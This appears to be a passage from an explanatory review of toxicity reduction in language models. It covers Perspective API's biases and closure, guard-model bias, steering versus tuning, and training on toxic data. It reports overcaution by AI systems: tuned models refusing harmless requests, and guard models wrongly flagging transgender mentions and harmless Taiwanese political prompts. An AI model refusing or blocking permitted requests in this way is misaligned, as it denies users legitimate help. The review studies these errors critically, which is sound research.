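The company repeatedly searched for requests that the current version handled badly, in either direction, and added them to the training examples. Finally, it trained Beam to match the word probabilities of the safety teacher and a second teacher that specialised in technical tasks.

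The last two stages had opposite effects. Reinforcement learning made the model refuse more often, which raised the rate of refusing harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms but cut the rate of answering harmless ones by 10.5%. Merging the teachers reversed much of this, changing the two rates by −4.4% and +9.9%. If the changes compound, the two stages together raised refusals of harmful requests by about 3.5% and cut answers to harmless ones by about 1.6%, so keeping the model useful removed much of the gain from reinforcement learning.

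On the company's own benchmark, the finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. The company built the benchmark to test safety, and it covers many kinds of harm besides hate, so neither figure measures how often the model does these things in ordinary use.

In an early trial with the same data and method, a safety teacher with 501 billion weights refused 48.7% fewer harmless requests than one with 100 billion. But it did worse on harmful requests, with a 3.1% lower pass rate.

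## What toxicity scores miss and what constraints wrongly suppress

Most of the toxicity figures for GPT-2, DExperts, SASA and TIDE come from Perspective API, and developers have used similar classifiers to filter training data and outputs. If these classifiers misclassify some kinds of text, measurements of how much toxicity a method removes will be wrong, and filters will suppress harmless writing.

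### How Perspective API arrives at a score

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, and it spread quickly because it was free, fast and easy to use. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data.

Jigsaw trained the classifier, a neural network, on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites that people had rated for toxicity. Jigsaw defines toxic text as both rude and likely to drive people away. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the raters' instructions required only one of the two, so the network learned a broader definition than the published one. The network also scores each text without information about its author, its target or the conversation before it. It scores only the first 501 characters, so it would miss an insult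 at the end of a long answer.

Researchers disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability, because Jigsaw had calibrated it: among comments that score 0.7, about 70% should be toxic. Hartmann and colleagues call the score uncalibrated, because Jigsaw normalised it on a collection in which half of the comments were toxic. Both descriptions can be right. If s is the score and q is the real share of toxic texts, and the texts otherwise resemble Jigsaw's collection, the probability that a text is toxic is:

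s × q / (s × q + (1 − s) × (1 − q))

When q is 50%, this chance equals s. When only 2% of texts are toxic, a text that scores 0.9 has a 16% chance of being toxic, because non-toxic texts far outnumber toxic ones. Most blocks in the example of a million answers were false alarms for the same reason.

Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's toxicity ratings with their own. On 100 web documents, they agreed with Perspective 88% of the time, with a correlation of 0.83. On 100 texts by GPT-2, agreement fell to 80% and the correlation to 0.65. With such small samples, the gap in agreement could be chance, but the drop in correlation is harder to explain that way. Perspective was trained on comments written by people, and the 20-token limit in the 2020 test can cut off a harmless word partway through, leaving a vulgar one.

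### Why tell-tale words cause both kinds of error

Suppose the word "gay" appears in 3% of toxic comments and 0.3% of harmless ones, because abusive people often target gay men. Seeing the word then makes the odds that a comment is toxic ten times higher. A classifier that relies heavily on this pattern will flag "I'm a gay man". Jigsaw found and published this fault in an early version of Perspective, then ran a public competition to reduce such errors.

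Dialect causes similar mistakes. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, describes a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues tested classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the problem lay with the raters, who labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers told them the likely dialect. In a later study, raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

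Toxicity scorers that rely on certain words also let hate speech through. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech. If it scores a politely worded slur as less toxic than "I'm a gay man", any threshold that blocks the slur will also block that harmless sentence.

The errors also vary by language. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found the opposite problem in German, which received significantly higher scores than other languages. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore stricter in some languages than in others.

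### Methods that please the grader

A detoxification method can reproduce the errors of the classifier that grades it. If the classifier that steers the model and the one that grades it both overrate the toxicity of text containing the word "gay", a model that avoids the word gets a better score without becoming less abusive. Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop in which Perspective labelled the training data, filtered it and then graded the resulting models.

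DExperts has been counted among the methods trained on Perspective's labels, but people rated its training comments. In Liu and colleagues' human evaluation, raters compared DExperts with untreated GPT-2 and with three other detoxification methods. In each comparison, they chose DExperts as less toxic more often than the alternative, so its advantage was not only an effect of Perspective's scoring.

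Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested the problem more thoroughly. They used a DeepMind model with 1.4 billion weights and three methods:

- **Data filter:** they retrained the model without documents that scored above a chosen Perspective threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
- **Output filter:** a separate classifier checked up to four continuations and released the first with a very low score, or the lowest-scoring one if none passed.
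- **PPLM:** they steered the model's internal calculations.

At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per setting, in a sample that deliberately over-represented high-scoring texts. The table gives Perspective's toxicity probability and the correlation between its scores and the human ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that Perspective and the raters ranked the texts in the same order, and 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated.

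| Method | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Strictest data filter | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Data and output filters | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.49 |

The human ratings also fell after detoxification, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But after strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the untreated model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those that did so after the strictest data filter. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and 34% unclear.

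This can happen even if a method does not exploit the classifier's mistakes. Suppose 100 continuations have high scores and 80 of them are toxic. If a method removes 70 of the toxic ones and 5 of the harmless ones, 25 remain, and 15 of those are harmless. The model produces less toxic text, but most of the remaining high scores are errors, so a developer who tries to eliminate them will mainly suppress harmless text.

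The correlations are weaker evidence, because PPLM raised the correlation instead of lowering it, and the figure for all three methods comes from a sample with only three continuations in the highest score band. Human ratings are also an imperfect standard, because the raters agreed only moderately with each other and their instructions did not say how to judge sarcasm, quoted abuse or rudeness towards Nazis.

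### Detoxified models and minority groups

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified GPT-2 Medium with four methods: further training on clean comments, PPLM, GeDi, and a filter that kept the least toxic of ten continuations. They measured the perplexity of harmless tweets for the first three, since a filter does not change the model's probabilities. Some tweets were in African American English, some expressed the same content in white-aligned English (the variety associated with white Americans), and some mentioned minority identities.

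PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets with identity mentions. Before detoxification, perplexity on African American English was already about three times that on white-aligned English, and the ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers strengthened GeDi to an extreme setting. This does not mean that the model's answers were 400 times worse.

Crowdworkers also noticed the damage when they compared the models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with those of untreated GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the text was less fluent, relevant and faithful in style after prompts in African American English than after the others, with the largest difference in relevance. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the rated comments used by all four methods, in which African American English and mentions of minority identities are too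 often labeled toxic. They warn that speakers of the dialect may have to change how they write to get good answers. They also mention Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

Welbl and colleagues found similar damage after filtering the training data. Their models became worse at predicting all kinds of text, but the decline was greater for text about actresses than about actors, and for African American English than for white-aligned English. When they prompted the untreated model with tweets in the two dialects, its toxicity probability, as measured by Perspective, was 0.72 after African American English and 0.59 after white-aligned English. Human raters gave the continuations almost equal average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10. A sample of 100 continuations per setting could miss a small real difference, but much of the gap probably came from the classifier.

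Perplexity can miss suppression by an output filter. If a filter that samples and rejects whole texts accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can multiply the perplexity of a text of n tokens by at most:

ε^(−1/n)

If the filter rejected 99% of texts about Muslims, the product would hardly ever mention them, but the perplexity of a 100-token text would rise by less than 5%. A deployer therefore needs to count how many harmless texts about each group the filter rejects.

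Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied a blocklist used to prepare C4, a collection of 365 million web pages. The filter removes every page that contains any word on the list, which was originally written to keep bad words out of a search engine's suggestions. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate each page's dialect.

| Most likely dialect | Share of pages removed |
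|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

In a large sample of removed pages, only 31% belonged to mainly sexual groups of documents. Others concerned medicine, law or politics. Among identity-related pages, those that mentioned sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. The researchers read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual.

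After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4's pages. Restoring the pages the blocklist removed would raise this to about 0.11%, so the blocklist made the dialect rarer but was not the main reason it was rare. These estimates are uncertain because the model used to identify the dialect was trained on tweets rather than web pages.

### Tests on current systems

Some current systems show similar biases. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guard models on English web sentences that mentioned gender or regional origin. All three flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones.

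| Guard model | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These rates are far higher than in ordinary text, because the researchers used sentences that at least one training-data filter had flagged. The sentences in the two columns also differ in content, so some of the gap may be justified. Two students who judged a sample would have kept 91.3% of the text that the guard models flagged. This figure is not an error rate, because the sample included extra cases that the systems classified differently. The students also decided whether to delete a document, not whether a chatbot should output the text.

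A guard model can also apply one country's political norms in another. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guard models for Taiwanese Mandarin, reports that Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless prompts, and that 18 of these 21 false alarms concerned politics. One flagged prompt asked the model to play the president of Taiwan and analyse the war in Ukraine neutrally. The study's own guard, adapted to Taiwan, wrongly flagged 0.2%, so local training data can remove much of this error.

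Language models also show dialect bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested favoured continuations in standard English even when the preceding text was in African American English. The study did not compare models with and without detoxification, so the cause could equally be detoxification or the dialect's scarcity in training data.

### The closure of Perspective API

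Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no help moving to another.

Even before the closure, results from different years were hard to compare, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without publishing version numbers or a list of changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored the 2020 prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public benchmark. A new method could therefore appear better than an old one just because its developers ran Perspective later.

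Updates can correct the classifier's bias and keep up with new slurs, so freezing it would not have been better. If Jigsaw had kept old versions available, researchers could have used the latest one for moderation and a fixed one for comparison. After the closure, nobody will be able to score new text with any version, so researchers won't be able to repeat even the 2026 replication of DExperts with the same classifier.

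Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to check old results and to see where a new classifier differs from Perspective, but not to grade a new model's output. Hartmann and colleagues also ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's versions and rating instructions.

The existing replacements all have drawbacks:

- **Detoxify** is open, so researchers can keep a fixed copy, but it learned from Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, an open classifier from the same developer, scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average. Detoxify is therefore not a fully independent check on methods such as TIDE.
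- **OpenAI's moderation service** is free, but the company sets its categories and can change the model behind the service's name.
- **Llama Guard and ShieldGemma** are open guard models that accept a written policy. Researchers can adapt the definition of toxicity to their purpose, but two studies with different policies measure different things.

For new studies, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human ratings where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions. They want a successor to Perspective to report results separately for each language and show where people disagree. A score of 0.5 could then mean that half of the raters found a text toxic, whereas Perspective's 0.5 means the classifier is unsure. The researchers propose shared funding and a permanent working group of academic associations but have not estimated the cost.

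### Language models as judges

Current language models can judge toxicity without relying so heavily on tell-tale words. They can read a whole conversation, follow a written definition and give reasons. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four such models in September 2026 on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English texts that includes harmless uses of suspicious words. Each model's score was the average of the share of hateful texts it caught and the share of harmless texts it passed, and all four scored between 95.3% and 96.6%.

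This is good evidence that the models can interpret the wording of a sentence, but weaker evidence that they can interpret context, because HateCheck has no conversations. HateCheck has also been public since 2021, so the models may have been trained on it. Wang and Song did not test Perspective on the same texts, so the size of any improvement over it is unknown.

Some models with high average scores were also worse at detecting hate against women. HateCheck contains 421 sentence templates, each repeated for seven groups with only the group changed, and 325 of these templates are hateful. For each group, Wang and Song calculated how much more often a model missed hate against that group than against the other six in the same templates. Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often, and DeepSeek Flash missed it 4.4 points more often. The other two models showed smaller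 gaps or none.

The models' explanations suggest why. Hy4 treated "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of one person but classified the same sentence about other groups as hate. This kind of contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed hate against women. The stated reasons may not be the real causes of the verdicts, but the verdicts did change when only the group changed. Giving the models HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap. It also made one model miss more hate against immigrants, whom the definition did not mention.

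False alarms were spread more evenly across groups. When the sentences were otherwise identical, most differences between groups disappeared, and the remaining problem was slurs that members of a group use among themselves. These models therefore seem less likely than early versions of Perspective to flag a sentence just because it names an identity, at least in English.

Taking a majority vote among several judges would not remove all of these errors. All four models failed on the same text 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, mostly because they counted abuse of individuals as hate speech and HateCheck did not.

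Closed models used as judges could also be withdrawn, as Perspective will be. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of language models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of those mentions, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. A researcher who uses an open model as a judge can keep its weights, instructions and settings, and repeat the same test years later.

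## Constraints, tuning and data compared on the same models

Two studies each tested several remedies side by side, which avoids most of the problems of comparing toxicity scores across studies. Gehman and colleagues (2020) used GPT-2. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained a series of small models on different mixtures of clean and abusive text, then tested prompting, tuning and steering on them.

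### Five remedies for GPT-2

Two of the five remedies in the 2020 trial changed GPT-2's weights by continuing its pretraining on about 150,000 web documents. One used documents from the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText. The other used a random sample, with a marker at the start of each document labelling it toxic or non-toxic, and then put the non-toxic marker before every prompt.

The other three remedies changed only the decoding. A word filter gave zero probability to any token that would complete a word on a public list of profanity and slurs. Vocabulary shifting learned a number w(t) for each token t, which was higher the more typical the token was of clean documents, and used it to adjust the probabilities:

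p′(t) ∝ p(t) × e^(3 × w(t))

The adjustment is the same in every context, so "stupid" gets the same penalty in an insult as in "stupidly generous". The last method was PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model's internal calculations.

The table gives the toxicity probabilities. The row for toxic text is a comparison, not a remedy.

| Change to GPT-2 | After non-toxic prompts | After toxic prompts |
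|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Further pretraining on toxic text | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Further pretraining with markers | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Word filter | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Further pretraining on clean text | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| PPLM (10 continuations per prompt) | 0.17 | 0.49 |

The word filter did little to reduce toxicity, even though Perspective API gives high toxicity scores to text containing the kind of words the filter blocked. Many insults contain no listed word, and the filter seems to have blocked only one way of dividing each word into tokens.

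The markers may have failed because the model had too few toxic examples to learn from. About 2% of OpenWebText is toxic, so a random sample of 150,000 documents would contain only about 3,000 toxic ones.

PPLM has the lowest figures, but the comparison favours it. It took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for GPT-2 alone, so the researchers sampled only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25, and used 10,000 prompts instead of 100,000. Fewer continuations mean fewer chances for a toxic one to appear. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, PPLM's toxicity probability over 25 continuations would be:

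1 − (1 − 0.17)^(25/10) = 0.37

If some prompts always led to toxic text and the rest never did, the figure would stay at 0.17. The true figure lies between the two estimates, and clean text's 0.23 falls within that range. For toxic prompts the range is 0.49 to 0.81, which also includes clean text's 0.59. PPLM also ran on GPT-2 Medium, a model nearly three times as large, and sampled only from the ten most probable tokens at each step. The trial therefore does not establish which remedy was better.

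It does show that both beat the simple filters by a wide margin. Further pretraining on clean text did so without slowing the model down, and it hardly affected the model's ability to predict ordinary web text, with perplexity rising from 18.0 to 18.6. Vocabulary shifting raised perplexity to 19.0. Gehman and colleagues don't report perplexity for PPLM or the word filter.

None of the remedies was reliable. For 327 prompts, every model in the study, treated or not, produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more for toxicity. The researchers did not test combinations of remedies. Welbl and colleagues later did so on a DeepMind model and found that a data filter and an output filter together left less toxicity than either alone.

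The trial is now mainly of historical interest. DExperts, published a year later, generated text much faster than PPLM, so slow generation was a weakness of PPLM and not of steering in general.

### Why toxic training data might help

Li and colleagues start from the finding that tuning leaves the ability to write toxic text in a model's weights. They reason that if developers cannot easily remove what a model knows about toxicity, it may be better to teach the model more about it, so that later methods can find and suppress it more precisely.

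Their explanation concerns how a model stores features, which are properties of text such as its language or its toxicity. A model can represent a feature as a direction in its internal representation. It has more features than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, and some overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

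E(i) = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other features j

Here v(i) and v(j) are directions of length 1. Suppose the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Steering the model 10 units away from toxicity then also moves it 8 units away from informal speech, so the text becomes less toxic but also stilted. With less overlap, the same steering would change the style less.

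To test whether rare features are more entangled, the researchers trained a tiny model on artificial sequences with 12 features, which it had to store in only four dimensions. One group of features was rare in the training data. As the researchers added more examples of this group, its entanglement fell sharply towards the other features' average of about 0.8.

They then trained versions of OLMo with about a billion weights. They gave every version the same amount of C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They trained each mixture twice, on 20 to 26 billion tokens.

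To look for a clearer representation of toxicity, they trained simple classifiers to tell toxic from harmless sentences in ToxiGen, the test set of implicit hate. Each classifier used the output of one attention head, a part of a layer that combines information from different tokens. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. But more heads gave high accuracy, which matters more than the average because steering used only 30 heads.

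The evidence fits the proposed mechanism but does not confirm it, because the researchers measured entanglement directly only in the tiny model. In the larger models, they measured how well a classifier could detect toxicity, and detection could improve for other reasons, such as greater familiarity with slang.

### The results at equal loss

The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text, which gave the best results under steering. Toxicity scores come from Perspective API and run from 0 to 100. "Web prompts" are a sample of the 2020 prompts. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a 0.1 increase in loss raises perplexity by about 11%.

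| Remedy | Clean model: ToxiGen | Clean model: web prompts | Clean model: loss | 10% model: ToxiGen | 10% model: web prompts | 10% model: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic text | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Tuning by examples | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 |
| Tuning by preferences (DPO) | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
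| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without any remedy, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. When both models got the same remedy, the 10% model was less toxic than the clean one in nearly every case. But the same strength of steering did more damage to the 10% model. Strong steering raised its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model, so their toxicity can only be compared fairly at equal loss.

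On the web prompts, the 10% model's advantage under steering disappears at higher losses. Strong steering of the clean model gave a toxicity score of 13.33 at a loss of 2.88, while medium steering of the 10% model gave 14.28 at 2.85. Some advantage remains at lower losses. A straight line between the clean model's weak and medium settings gives a score of about 24 at a loss of 2.65, where the 10% model scored 20.

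On ToxiGen, the 10% model did much better than the clean model at every level of loss. In the same high-loss comparison, it scored 8.19 and the clean model scored 19.82. Part of this gap may come from the set-up. The classifiers that separate toxic from harmless text inside the model were also trained on ToxiGen, so a clearer internal representation of its sentences would help most on this test.

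The best support for the main claim comes from prompting and DPO, not steering. With a simple instruction, both models had a loss of 2.62, so their toxicity scores can be compared without adjustment, and the 10% model was less toxic on both tests. DPO lowered the clean model's score on the web prompts only from 31.15 to 29.67, but lowered the 10% model's from 46.08 to 13.02 at almost the same loss. Overlap between the steering data and the test cannot explain either result.

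Whether steering beats tuning depends on the model and the test. On the clean model, medium steering was far more effective than DPO at about the same loss. On the 10% model, DPO did better than steering on the web prompts but worse on ToxiGen. The comparison also favours steering, which used examples labelled for toxicity, while both kinds of tuning used general instruction and preference data. DPO worked well for Lee and colleagues, who used preference pairs chosen for toxicity.

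Li and colleagues' table does not support their claim that weakly steering the 10% model beat all the alternatives while keeping the lowest loss. Strong steering of the clean model gave a lower score on the web prompts, and the simple instruction gave a lower loss. They also call their results a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic text, which is too strong a claim for a small model trained twice on each mixture. Toxicity after steering rose again when 4chan text exceeded 10%, and they advise developers to find the best proportion for their own models by experiment.

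The result is consistent with Maini and colleagues' finding that filtering alone can backfire. Both experiments suggest that developers should judge training data by how the model behaves after tuning, not before. But the 4chan recipe has a drawback for a company that publishes its weights, because anyone who switches off the steering gets a model that scores 46 on the web prompts instead of 31.

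### Few comparisons on tuned assistants

Most of this evidence comes from base models, while the public mostly uses tuned assistants. Saglam and Kalogerias tested TIDE and competing methods on base models because these are more likely to produce toxic text, and left out methods that require retraining the model. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues also used only base models to test a new form of activation steering in *Right Token, Right Time* (2026). Few studies compare constraints with tuning on current assistants, and those that do use fairly small open models.

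*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Universitat Pompeu Fabra and Apple, is the broadest comparison. It covers instructions, tuning by examples and three kinds of activation steering on four models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The researchers used prompts written to draw out toxic text. Another language model rated the answers for toxicity, and it agreed exactly with human raters on 172 of 200 texts.

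All three kinds of steering reduced toxicity more than instructions or tuning did. Steering usually reduced toxicity at least mildly in instruction-tuned models, but it was less effective there than in base models, and it tended to weaken as models grew. If these trends continue, results from GPT-2 and other base models overstate the benefit of adding activation steering to a large assistant. Macocco and colleagues suggest that larger models may have stronger tendencies that are harder to change, but they did not test this.

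Their results are weaker evidence about tuning in general, because the tuning used only 455 examples and 30 training steps and changed only a small set of added weights. A developer's safety tuning is far more extensive. *LinEAS* (2025) makes a similar comparison with even less data. Its steering method learned from 32 toxic and 32 harmless comments and cut the toxicity of Google's Gemma 2 2B by a factor of 5.5. An instruction to continue "in a non-toxic way" did not help the four models tested, and made toxicity worse on one measure. The study also tuned the models by reinforcement learning on the same comments. Such tests are useful to someone with very little data, but they do not show what tuning can achieve with thousands of examples.

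In a related experiment, Macocco and colleagues steered models towards a chosen topic and found that perplexity was a poor measure of fluency. Across all the models and methods, perplexity had no correlation with the fluency ratings, while the share of distinct words in a text had a correlation of 0.81. One model, for example, began to repeat "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which has a low perplexity because it is easy to predict. Some steering methods may therefore have damaged text more than their perplexity suggests. Li and colleagues calculated their loss on existing web text, so it avoids this error but does not directly measure the quality of the steered models' writing.

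Dong and colleagues combined tuning with a constraint. They applied their method, DSCD, which compares the probabilities from different layers, to Qwen2 7B Instruct and to a version of Llama 2 7B without safety tuning. They also tuned each model on examples and, separately, with DPO. The table gives the average share of safe answers to prompts designed to get past safety training.

| Remedy | Qwen2 7B Instruct | Llama 2 7B without safety tuning |
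|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 36% |
| DSCD | 58% | 51% |
| Tuning by examples | 56% | 72% |
| Tuning by examples, plus DSCD | 73% | 75% |
| DPO | 51% | 56% |
| DPO, plus DSCD | 54% | 61% |

On Qwen2, which had already had safety tuning, the constraint and the extra tuning by examples helped about equally, and together they helped more than either alone. On the Llama model, tuning by examples accounted for most of the improvement, though it also cut the fluency score from 6.9 to 4.3. One would expect this pattern if the first round of safety tuning brings the largest gain and leaves less for later rounds to add.

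The percentages suggest small samples, with about 50 prompts of each kind for the tuned Qwen2 models and 135 for the untreated model. The 16-point gain from adding DSCD to tuning by examples is probably real, but the 3-point gain from adding it to DPO could be chance. The prompts were also deliberate attacks, so the table does not show how much either method would reduce rudeness towards ordinary users.

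### Paying once or for every answer

A developer pays for training once per model, whereas a constraint adds a cost to every answer. If training costs T and the constraint costs c per answer, the two cost the same after n answers:

n = T / c

Li and colleagues trained each of their models in at most 12 hours on 16 graphics processors, or about 690,000 processor-seconds. PPLM added 13.8 seconds to each continuation in the 2020 trial, so it would use the same processor time after only about 50,000 continuations. A constraint that added a tenth of a second would reach that total after almost seven million. These comparisons are rough because the two studies used different models and hardware, but they show that whether training or a constraint uses less processor time depends heavily on the constraint and the amount of traffic.

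Adjusting an existing model takes much less training than building a new one. Gehman and colleagues further pretrained GPT-2 on about 150,000 documents, compared with the 8 million in its original corpus. Tuning also barely slows later answers. In Dong and colleagues' tests, tuning Qwen2 with examples raised the running time from 74.5 to 75.7 seconds. The faster version of DSCD raised it to 86.5 seconds on the original model and to 104.3 on the tuned one.

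Constraints can be inexpensive, however. Anthropic's probe and classifier together add less than 1% to the cost of running the model. For a model that costs $1 million a year to run, that is less than $10,000, which may well be less than the cost of a new round of tuning and safety tests. DSCD's 16% overhead on the original Qwen2 would come to $160,000.

Activation steering takes little extra time, but it lowers the quality of the text. In Li and colleagues' experiment, strong steering raised the clean model's perplexity on ordinary web text by about a third, and a deployer who leaves such steering on also steers harmless answers. Eshraghi and colleagues try to limit the damage by steering only a fixed share of tokens. Their software steers when the text has drifted furthest from the desired behaviour, and one version also considers how long the drift has lasted. This method changed the model's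 behaviour more and preserved fluency better than other ways of choosing the same number of tokens.

A company that replaces its model may also have to rebuild parts of its constraints. When Saglam and Kalogerias moved from GPT-2 to newer models, they could reuse only two of the six earlier methods they had tested, RAD and SASA. The other four relied on parts that their developers had built for GPT-2. A classifier that reads only finished text can stay in place when the model changes, but its error rates need new tests because the new model will make different mistakes.
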